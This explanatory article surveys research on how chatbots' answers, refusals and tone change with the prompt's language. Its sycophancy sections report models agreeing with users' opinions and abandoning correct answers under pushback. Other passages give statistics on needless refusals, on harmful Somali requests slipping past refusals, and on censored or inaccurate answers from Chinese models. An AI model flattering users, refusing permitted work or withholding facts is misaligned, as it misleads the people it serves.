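The gap on voter questions was 16 percentage points, although the report gives it as 14 in one place. Almost two thirds of the gap came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 64% to 40% and Meta's Muse Spark from 61% to 38%.

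Each prompt ran only once per language, so there is no baseline for how much answers vary within a language. With 900 voter answers in each language, chance is still unlikely to explain the overall 16-point gap. GPT-5.5's 7-point gap is less certain because it rests on 150 answers per language. Some prompts also differ between the two languages. For instance, Michigan's English question on postal voting asks whether voters must request a ballot before every election. The Spanish version omits this, so the answers to it may well be less complete.

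The types of source cited hardly changed with language. On voter questions, about 60% of all citations went to government sites and 25% to civic nonprofits, and de la Fuente and colleagues found no significant difference between English and Spanish for any chatbot. Their categories are broad, though, and two government pages can differ in how current or detailed they are. A clearer difference appeared in answers with no citations, which the chatbots probably wrote without searching. Only a third of those answers to voter questions were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. This fits the finding in *Sources of Truth* that some products cite less outside English.

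Voter questions have correct answers, so the 16-point gap measures quality rather than stance. On the leading questions, which are closer to contested ones, the chatbots refuted false claims at nearly the same rate in both languages. The researchers attribute this to extensive news coverage and fact-checking of past fraud claims, and warn that results might differ for newer or more local claims. Only Muse Spark's sources shifted with the language of these questions. It took 36% of its citations from news media when asked in English and 25% when asked in Spanish, and it cited more social media in Spanish. GPT-5.5 relied mainly on government sites in both languages.

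### Why comparing countries does not isolate language

In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), Damião, Almeida and colleagues audited four search engines and two chatbots before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. For the European election, they asked neutral questions such as "Who should I vote for" for Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal, and counted which political families the results mentioned. All four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right most often. Overall, the chatbots were more balanced than the search engines and refused to answer more often.

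The search engines received the questions in both English and each country's main language, so comparing results within one country can isolate the effect of language. The chatbots received them only in the local language, as a proxy for the user's location. If a chatbot mentions the radical right more in Polish than in Portuguese, the prompt language might be the cause, but Poland and Portugal also have different parties, polls and news coverage, so a sensible answer would differ between them in any language. Language is also an imprecise proxy for location, since a prompt in German doesn't indicate whether the user lives in Germany or Austria.

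Copilot could search the live web and ChatGPT could not, so a difference between their answers might come from retrieval or from the models. The European comparison also includes only 128 chatbot answers in total, across two products and five countries.

### Searching in several languages at once

Retrieval can make a chatbot's answers in different languages more alike, depending on the languages of the passages it retrieves. In the BordIRlines experiments, models answered questions about disputed territories from memory, with passages in the query language only, or with passages in English and all the claimants' languages. Consistency was the share of answer pairs, across languages, that named the same country. With passages only in the query language, GPT-4o-mini's consistency fell from 79% to 72% and GPT-4o's fell from 80% to 77%. Consistency for Command-R, which Cohere trained for retrieval,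 rose from 64% to 74% with query-language passages and to 79% with passages in several languages.

The researchers also scored geopolitical bias, meaning how much the country a model named depended on the language of the question. Command-R's score fell from 28.7 without retrieval to 12.2 with same-language passages and 5.9 with multilingual ones. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 23.6 to 0.9 with multilingual passages. When the researchers supplied passages in a language other than the question's, the bias reversed direction, which is good evidence that the passages were changing the answers. On Crimea, GPT-4o-mini favoured Russia without retrieval and Ukraine with Wikipedia passages. Most of the passages that took a side supported Ukraine.

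The questions were multiple-choice, and Wikipedia has a neutrality rule, which state media lack. Searching the open web in Russian and Ukrainian would bring in more sharply opposed accounts and might not have the same moderating effect.

Searching only in English produced the most consistent answers, but it did so by giving everyone the English account rather than several accounts. On the Spratly Islands, English-only passages changed some Chinese-language answers from China to Vietnam, although the passages were largely neutral. The English queries that ChatGPT adds may also make its answers more uniform across languages, but Rudzki's analysis did not compare the answers for stance.

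Putting every language into one pool doesn't help English speakers much either. When the BordIRlines system searched the combined pool with an English question, 94% of the passages it returned were in English. A developer could instead run a separate search in each relevant language and reserve places for the results, or translate every passage into one language before ranking. In the numerical example above, translation would give both passages the same third number and put the better one first, though it would have to preserve distinctions such as that between "rejoined" and "annexed". Park and Lee found that adding translated passages, together with text rewritten from the model's own knowledge, improved answers. Park and colleagues combined several languages in the query, which worked better than translating the query into English.

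Newer systems let the model choose which language to search in. *MARS* (2026) trains search agents, which are models that run many searches in a row, on Wikipedia collections separated by language. The agents' instructions describe the question's language as a useful starting point and tell them to search in another language when it may have better evidence. *CocoonBench* (2026) tests whether agents can do this, using questions whose evidence is spread over several languages, and checks that searches in a single language don't reveal the answer. An agent has to keep searching on these questions because its first search leaves something missing. But a Ukrainian search about Crimea returns what looks like a complete answer, so an agent could stop without reading a Russian or English page.

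## How training text in one language shapes answers in that language

A chatbot that doesn't search the web relies on its training, and its training text differs from language to language. If Russian pages about 2014 mostly use "rejoined" and Ukrainian pages mostly use "annexed", a model learns both wordings. A question in Russian then makes the wording of Russian pages more likely in the answer, whether or not the developer intends it.

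Models read text as tokens, which are single characters or short pieces of words. Chinese and English have few tokens in common, so a model does not automatically connect what it learns about Xi Jinping from Chinese pages with his name in English. Russian and Ukrainian use similar alphabets and share many word fragments, so more of what a model learns in one may carry over to the other.

But models also share some knowledge across languages. A chatbot can often state in Ukrainian a fact that appears mainly on English pages. The model could be linking "Crimea", "Крым" and "Крим" to one internal concept and attaching facts to that concept instead of to the words. The language of the question would then affect only the wording of the answer. If most of the training text is in English, answers in every other language might also reflect the emphasis of English pages.

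These two accounts predict different results:

| Test | If knowledge stays with its language | If languages share concepts learned mostly from English |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one question in two languages | Answers differ where the two bodies of text differ | Answers agree and resemble the English one |
| Train the model further on Chinese text | Answers in Chinese change most | Answers in all languages change by similar amounts |
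| Then ask in languages that share tokens with Chinese | They change more than other languages do | Shared tokens make little difference |

Both could be partly right. A model might have one store of facts about the referendum and still choose "rejoined" in Russian, because it picks its words at the end of the process and follows common usage in the language it is writing.

### Evidence that models work in English internally

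A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, h. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix, W, to get a score for every token it could write next, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W h)

The softmax function makes every score positive and scales the scores so that they add up to 1. In a method called the logit lens, researchers can apply this final step to a middle layer instead, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues used the method on Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose training text was 89% English. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) reports their finding that when Llama 2 translated French into Chinese, it translated the French into English first.

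How far this applies to other models depends on the method researchers use. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, repeated the test with translations between non-English languages. Llama 2 still gave English words a high probability in its later layers. Aya-23, a more multilingual model, gave them a lower probability, and Apertus, the most multilingual of the three, gave them the lowest. They then used a second method, which ignores words and finds the language whose typical hidden states most resemble the one being examined. On the same open-ended questions, this method detected much less English than the logit lens did, and more of the question's own language.

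Nobody can observe a model's working language directly, so Bayazit and colleagues can't tell which method is more accurate. Their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The researchers had expected post-training, which often uses less multilingual text than pretraining, to push models towards English, but it made little difference.

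Models may use English as a go-between only because so much of their training text is in English. According to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Swallow, a version of Llama 2 adapted to Japanese, and the Japanese model LLM-jp default to their own dominant training language. The paper also cites 2025 work that found language-independent concepts in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and treats this as a sign that some models no longer use English as a go-between. *LinguaMap* (2026), which studies how individual layers handle language, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from 2025 research by Lindsey and colleagues, that multilingual models often default to English.

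### Models that write their reasoning in English

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so at least part of the process is visible. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) tested five open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and one from OpenAI. The models reasoned mostly in English whatever the language of the question, but tended to give the final answer in the user's language. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) describes this as the default for open reasoning models.

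Developers can change the language a model reasons in. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), researchers trained models on one language at a time and rewarded them for reasoning either in English or in that language. The models used English in 90.7% of attempts when rewarded for English, and the training language in 94.9% when rewarded for that. On questions in languages that this training had not covered, the models rewarded for English still reasoned mostly in English. The models rewarded for using the training language split their reasoning between that language (51%), the language of the question (35%) and English (9%).

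*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question, which gives developers a reason to prefer English. It also found that models sometimes make mistakes when they translate the question into English. Reasoning in English would probably make answers to a question about Crimea more alike across languages, but they would miss any distinction lost in the translation.

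Most of this research uses translation exercises, mathematics or general-knowledge questions, which have correct answers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), for example, tracks how evidence for the correct answer builds up from layer to layer. It finds similar paths across languages, and the languages with the most training text stay closest to English. A question such as whether historical ties outweigh recognised borders has no such answer to track, and a model that solves an equation the same way in every language might still describe a government differently in each.

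### Chinese state media in training text

In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tested political questions. They argue that governments that control the media also shape, intentionally or not, what chatbots learn in the national language. They support this with six studies, five of them about China.

The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department gives newspapers scripted articles to print. The team used 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to such scripts, and another 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both state-coordinated media. They searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, which contains about 190 million documents in Chinese.

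The researchers compared each pair of documents by counting the five-word sequences in each and taking the cosine between the two sets of counts, a measure that retrieval systems also use to match a query with a passage. They treated a cosine of 0.2 or more as a match. To check this threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above it. One judged that 86% of the pairs showed copying from one another or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

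About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98%, while documents about football or the weather stayed near the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest repeated the wording elsewhere, and many were web pages where only a section of the text matched.

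The researchers counted 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but they found the matching documents by their wording and the Wikipedia documents by their web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio was 12, which is the fairer figure and still large.

The first study shows only that the text is available to developers, and a company could have filtered it out. The second study therefore tested whether commercial models had learned it. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced something close to the other ten. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

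Waight and colleagues checked how many different endings each opening had in CulturaX and found that the state-coordinated phrases were less predictable than the comparison phrases. The models were therefore very probably trained on this wording, rather than just guessing the endings of formulaic official phrases. Neither of these two studies addresses whether this training changed the models' answers to political questions.

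### Changing the training text

The third study is the experiment that most directly tests cause and effect. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, which had seen hardly any Chinese, and trained three copies of it further, each on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of a different kind:

- scripted news;
- other news from the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted news by topic, year and length;
- general web text from CulturaX, without any documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

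Every copy then received the same post-training on 6,706 mostly English examples, so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training. If the extra documents had made no difference, each copy would have given the more favourable answer about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the first copy did so almost 80% of the time.

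The copies differed only in the extra documents, so those documents caused the change. But all three kinds of text, including the general web text, made answers more favourable to China. Some of the effect therefore came from Chinese text in general, which may be more favourable to China for ordinary reasons or because censorship has removed criticism from it. The effect of scripting itself is how much more scripted news shifted answers than the other two kinds did.

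After training on 64,000 documents, the copies differed clearly on some questions. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web text both answered that it is. The copy trained on scripted news called China a democratic country and cited "people's democracy". The differences were less clear on other questions. Asked whether China's local elections are fair, even the copy trained on web text answered with an unqualified yes and described a multi-party system, while the copy trained on unscripted state news mentioned unfair rules and government influence.

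In the experiment, the effect was strongest for questions in simplified Chinese, the language of the training documents, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Those three languages rank in the same order by how many tokens they share with the documents. This fits the account in the table above in which knowledge stays with its language. But answers in English also became somewhat more favourable, which would not have happened if knowledge stayed entirely within its language. Chinese state media could therefore influence answers in English too, and comparing answers in the two languages would miss that part of the effect.

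Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, gave similar results. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which suggests that post-training in a language can undo some of pretraining's effect on answers in that language. This is relevant to commercial chatbots, whose developers may post-train in many languages.

The biggest doubt about the experiment is how closely it resembles the way companies train their models. The copies read the state-coordinated documents last, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers for general readers, urges caution for this reason. The team also trained only a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure how strong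 the effect is in ChatGPT or Claude.

### Asking commercial models in Chinese and English

Outsiders can't retrain commercial models, so the researchers in the fourth study varied the language of the question instead. In November 2023, they asked GPT-3.5 questions in Chinese and in English about leaders, institutions and political systems. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer that reflected better on its subject, without knowing which one came from the Chinese question.

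For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. Ordinary variation between runs can't explain the result for China, because it would favour each language equally often. The 52.8% is an average, and on some of those questions most assistants preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt, while on others most preferred the answer to the English one. GPT-3.5's answers may therefore have differed by language there too, without the assistants consistently preferring those in one language.

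The researchers then used LLM graders to cover four models and 828 prompts about China, Russia, North Korea, Germany, Britain and the United States. For prompts about China, the Chinese version produced the more favourable answer in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Of each company's two models, the more capable one had the larger gap between languages. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the English-speaking countries. Correcting the graders' scores against a sample of human judgements barely changed the results.

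These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model whose Chinese answers were always slightly more favourable would score 100%.

The researchers controlled the language of the prompt, so the comparison is good evidence that asking in Chinese changes the answer, as long as the translations match well. It is weaker evidence of why the answer changes. State media in the training text would produce this pattern, but so would Chinese writing that is more favorable to China without any government involvement, or post-training that worked less consistently in Chinese. A model might also infer who is asking from the language and adjust its answer. The similar pattern in the Llama experiment makes training text a likely part of the explanation.

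The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions from real users. It took 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The team also estimated that about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a question or request about Chinese politics. In nearly half of these, the user wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work, so a slant in the answer could end up in documents that other people read.

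### Press freedom and answers in 37 languages

In the sixth study, researchers tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one government's media policy would affect much of the text in that language. They asked about each country, its institutions and its leaders in English and in the national language, using about 134 prompts per country, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

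The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the answer in English. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the answer in the national language was more critical. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the press freedom index with other measures of censorship and media freedom, and when they used Spanish instead of English for the comparison. When they used Chinese, it held for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet.

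This study is correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Several of them, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, have languages with little text online. Models might simply be blander or more polite in such languages, which could produce the same results. To test this, the researchers asked models about the United States and China in all 37 languages. Answers about the United States did not follow the pattern, which is evidence against general politeness as the explanation. Answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

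The 37 countries include Ukraine but not Russia, so the study can't compare the two sides of the Crimea dispute. A later section covers a study that used questions in 112 languages about the war in Ukraine.

Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, some of them harmless, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. Their two main limitations are that their collections capture only some of the state's influence on Chinese media, and that no experiment can recreate a commercial model that was never trained on such text. They believe the influence on chatbots has so far been unintentional. They also don't think it is unique to governments, because a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries suggested that public health agencies can shape answers in the same way.

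The companies could settle some of this by disclosing the text their models were trained on. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a Fortune article on the research, reports that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

### Newer models

The models in the Nature paper date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since retired most of them. So the researchers reran the work on models that were current when the paper appeared. *Model Audit*, a page on their website, covers nine: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and 4.3, and DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro. They used the same 828 prompts but had six LLMs grade the answers instead of one. Every model still described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

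The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Its Chinese answers were more favourable to China than its English ones in 59% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no language effect. But its English answers were already strongly favourable. In English, it described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy", a phrase from official Chinese rhetoric. The small gap therefore doesn't show that this model treats China more even-handedly than the others do.

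The researchers dealt with this by comparing models with each other as well as languages. *Cross-Model Audit* treats each combination of model and language as a player in a tournament. In each match, a grader picks the more favourable of two answers. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from such results, gives each player i a strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

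DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 40 times the odds of the average model, so its answer about China would win about 40 out of 41 matches against an average opponent. The 59% from comparing its own two languages corresponds to odds of only 1.4 to 1, so language accounts for very little of how this model describes China. This is consistent with the shared-concept account, because a model trained largely on Chinese text could carry that text's emphasis into English. Deliberate post-training in both languages could have the same effect, and the audit's results fit both explanations.

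The replication of the 37-country study, *Cross-National Audit*, also found more favourable answers in the national language in countries where the press is less free. Good Authority's plot of the GPT-5.5 results shows the same pattern as the older models.

The old and new figures are hard to compare because the method for handling refusals changed. The original studies mostly sent refusals to the grader, and a refusal usually lost to a real answer. The replications drop any prompt that a model refused in either language. Across the 37 countries, GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro 33.6%, so the DeepSeek results cover only the two thirds of prompts it answered. Some Chinese models refuse more in one language than in the other, and the new figures leave out this language effect.

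### A study that found little difference

Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, asked models to judge governments and found that the prompt language hardly mattered. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the political history of twelve countries, decade by decade, rating the power of the state and the power of civil society from 0 to 10. The study averaged their scores. For France, China, Iran, Chile and Lebanon, Songhori repeated the scoring with the prompts translated into the country's main language.

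The scores typically moved by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Iran's moved most, by 0.53. For 2020, the last year covered, the shift averaged 0.33 points. The scores also matched closely across languages on when each country's state or society had gained or lost power, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.99. Results differed more between models than between languages. Songhori did not run the English test a second time, so some of this small shift could be due to chance.

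This study and the Nature paper might differ for several reasons without either being wrong. This study's scale rates how powerful a state is, not how good it is, so admirers and critics of the Chinese government could both give it a 9. The prompts defined each band of the scale, told the models to be neutral and supplied the scores for earlier decades, which leaves less room for the language to affect the answer than an open question such as "What is your view on Xi Jinping?" does. The output fields also stayed in English.

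The two studies also measure different things, and a small shift can produce a large win rate if it is consistent. Suppose graders scored answers for favourability from 0 to 10, and answers in Chinese scored 0.3 points higher on average. If the gaps within pairs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, the Chinese answer would score higher in 77% of pairs. That is close to the human raters' 75.3%, even though the average shift is as small as Songhori's.

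Songhori also noticed that the models frequently wrote their reasoning and summaries in English even when the prompt was in another language. Translating the prompt may therefore have changed little about how the models reached their scores, so Songhori treats the measured shifts as a lower bound on how sensitive models are to language. But if a chatbot normally reasons in English, the small measured shift is what its users encounter.

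## How refusals, caution and tone differ by language

Post-training largely determines whether a model answers a question about Crimea, how many qualifications it adds and how readily it agrees with the user. For this training, developers need people to write good answers, rate responses and collect requests that the model should refuse, and they can find those people more easily for English than for Twi. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2025 survey of 144 safety datasets found 113 (78.5%) were entirely in English.

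### How far post-training carries over

Suppose a developer rewards a model, in English only, for describing both sides of a territorial dispute. Its Ukrainian answers should become more balanced too if it recognises such disputes in much the same way in both languages, but they won't if it has only learned to react to certain English phrases.

Training in one language often changes a model's answers in others. In *CroCo* (2026), two small models were trained on their own answers, ranked by a reward model (a program that scores answers in place of human raters). The reward model had learned only from English ratings, yet answers improved in most languages. According to the paper, this works because a reward model only has to rank answers correctly within each language, even if its scores run higher in one language than another. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) found that English-only preference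 training shifted political answers similarly in five languages. In *GRPO Beyond English*, models trained in one language also improved in others, and English was often not the best training language. For two of the models, training in Bengali improved Chinese the most. Swahili and Telugu benefited less from training in other languages and more from training in their own.

Models that refuse harmful requests in English may not refuse them in other languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) put 100 harmful requests to four open models in English and in Somali. Llama 3.1 8B refused all of them in English and 7 in Somali. Gemma 2 9B, the most consistent of the four, refused all 100 in English and 60 in Somali. The models may have failed to refuse some Somali requests because they misunderstood them, in which case their answers would have been little help.

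Caution varies even among widely spoken languages, so a language's rarity doesn't fully explain it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) put a mention of a supreme court in front of harmless requests that sound risky. The mention made Apertus, a highly multilingual open model, refuse more often in French, but the effect was much weaker in German. The researchers checked by hand that the German answers weren't refusals their software had missed. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that when models had to rewrite hateful text in cleaner language, needless refusals were much more common in Spanish and consistently rare in Chinese.

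Chatbots now refuse ordinary questions too rarely for languages to differ much. *HealMed* (2026) asked open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them overall and 2% in Zulu, its highest rate. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Uneven refusals therefore matter mainly on subjects where developers have trained models to be careful, such as politics.

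### Answers that change without changing sides

A chatbot might favour neither side of the Crimea question in all three languages, but write four paragraphs in English, two sentences in Ukrainian and, in Russian, only a polite suggestion to consult official sources. It might also agree with a user's loaded opening remark in one language and correct it in another. Researchers call the habit of agreeing too readily sycophancy.

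In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) took 353 opinions from tweets about abortion, climate change, feminism and atheism. They told three models that a friend held each opinion and asked the models for their own stance, in English and five other languages. GPT-4o then sorted the answers. The counts below cover some of the languages.

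| Model | Language | Agree | Disagree | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | English | 11 | 14 | 328 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Arabic | 73 | 96 | 184 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Spanish | 14 | 118 | 221 |
| GPT-4o mini | English | 63 | 39 | 251 |
| GPT-4o mini | Arabic | 160 | 0 | 193 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | English | 39 | 219 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | French | 153 | 33 | 167 |

The researchers emphasise that Claude and GPT agreed with the tweets most often in Arabic. That is a fair summary for GPT-4o mini, which never disagreed in Arabic. But Claude's disagreements also rose, from 14 to 96, so it mainly became less neutral in Arabic. The tweets included opinions for and against, so agreeing with more of them doesn't by itself mean favouring one side. Each model answered each prompt only once per language, so the results don't show how much its answers vary within the same language.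 Chance might explain the small gap between Claude's 11 agreements in English and 14 in Spanish, but is very unlikely to explain the gap between 11 in English and 73 in Arabic. All three models are now old.

Models may be more likely to go along with users in languages for which they had less training text. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six small open models in 38 languages. For each prompt they wrote one reply that went along with the user and one that refused or disagreed, then checked which one the model rated as more probable. All six models rated the agreeable reply higher more often in languages such as Khmer and Lao than in languages such as Spanish and Chinese. The gap ranged from 11 to 36 percentage points and was about as large for harmless topics as for dangerous ones. A model with very poor Khmer might choose almost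 at random, which would raise a low rate towards 50% even if the model had no tendency to agree. But random choice can't explain the rates above 70% that several models reached on dangerous topics.

Among languages with plenty of training text, a model can give in to pushback most often in English. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, asked factual questions in six such languages and then challenged the answers, for example by claiming that most people disagreed. On one set of questions, Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English and 10% in Japanese. GPT-5.4 mini abandoned between 16% and 26% in every language.

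Sometimes the content of a prompt matters more than its language. In *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, Sattigeri (2026) translated 50 English prompts literally into Hindi. This raised one model's agreement rate by 2 percentage points, or one prompt. Rewriting the prompts to suit Indian culture raised it by another 14 points.

### Claude's tone in 20 languages

Those experiments used prompts written by researchers. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, instead covers 309,815 real conversations in which users asked for something subjective, such as advice or feedback. The sample includes about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

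An earlier Anthropic project had listed 3,307 values that Claude's responses expressed, and the researchers grouped these by hand into 339. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in each conversation. The researchers used a statistical method to find which values tended to appear together and to arrange them along four axes. For instance, an encouraging answer is less likely to stress accuracy, so encouragement and accuracy sit at opposite ends of one axis.

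| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Languages that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | accommodation, respect for preferences | responsible guidance, harm reduction | most deference in Arabic, most caution in English |
| Warmth or rigour | positive framing, encouragement | accuracy, transparency | most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, most rigour in English and Russian |
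| Depth or brevity | nuance, critical thinking | brevity, compliance | depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
| Candour or execution | honesty, transparency | focus on results, optimisation | candour in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

The largest differences between languages were in warmth and rigour. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

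People may also ask for different things in different languages. If Hindi speakers asked for more wedding speeches and Russian speakers for more code reviews, Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even if language had no effect on its tone. The researchers therefore adjusted statistically for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. This helps, but it is a weaker control than matched prompts, because the conversations still come from different people who phrased their requests differently.

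The labels may also be biased by language. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, did the labelling. It might judge the same degree of politeness differently in Hindi and in English. Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule it out entirely. The four axes also account for only about 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments.

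These results average over subjective requests of every kind, from job decisions to quarrels with friends, so they don't measure stance on contested topics. An answer about Crimea could become warmer in Arabic while giving the same account of 2014, or it could also change in substance. Claude challenged assumptions and asked for evidence more often in English and Russian, and a model that does this less in Hindi might accept a loaded question about a border without challenge. Testing that would require matched questions about borders in different languages.

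Anthropic says it isn't yet sure how much of the variation is desirable. Languages have different conversational norms, and Claude may be following them, or training may have worked better in some languages than in others. Claude's constitution doesn't specify how its values should vary between languages. Extra politeness in Hindi is easier to defend, as good manners, than correcting a user's false assumption less often because of the language they wrote in.

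### Questions that the Chinese government censors

Chinese developers also have legal reasons to make their models refuse. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some in 2023 and others in 2025. They drew the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that the government had censored on social media. In each question they asked the model to describe a person, event, organisation or law, and they usually repeated the question in 100 separate conversations.

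| Model | Refusals to Chinese prompts | Completely inaccurate answers to Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 10% | 8% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version (US) | 2.8% | not scored |
| GPT-4 (US) | about 2% | 10% |
| Llama 2 (US) | 1.3% | not scored |
| GPT-4o (US) | 0–0.1% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 0% | 6–7% |

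Models also withheld information without refusing to answer. One Chinese model described internet censorship as lawful management and never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another answer wrongly identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Excluding refusals, Ernie Bot's answers averaged about 250 characters, half the length of GPT-3.5's. But ChatGLM, also a Chinese model, gave longer answers than GPT-4.

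Pan and Xu report that all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Saying "all" is slightly too strong, since GPT-3.5 refused no prompts in Chinese and Ernie Bot received none in English. They plot the English refusal rates but don't list the numbers.

Some prompts in the full list that Pan and Xu published don't match exactly across languages. One asks about the "three years of difficulty" in Chinese and the Great Chinese Famine in English. Another asks about online commentators in Chinese and the "50 Cent Party" in English, a mocking name for people paid to post in the government's favour. The blunter English wording could cause extra refusals in English and hide part of the language gap.

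### Model origin and prompt language as causes

Chatbots could refuse questions in Chinese because Chinese training text lacks censored material, or because Chinese law requires developers to make them refuse. In Pan and Xu's results, asking in English didn't remove most of the refusals, so the language is unlikely to be the whole cause. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against a general lack of ability as the explanation. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model based on a version from before the 2023 rules, refused least often, though its academic origins might also explain that. Pan and Xu say that their study can't prove the rules caused the refusals.

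In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and a minimal share in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI calls this a test of censorship, but agreeing with a talking point is different from refusing to answer, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Pan and Xu's.

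*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports nearly the opposite. Its testers put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to three Chinese chatbots, and the refusals and official-sounding answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The results may differ because Chinese companies' chat services add filters that can block a question or an answer regardless of what the model would have written. CAISI ran the open models on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and if it did the same with Kimi, those filters did not affect its results.

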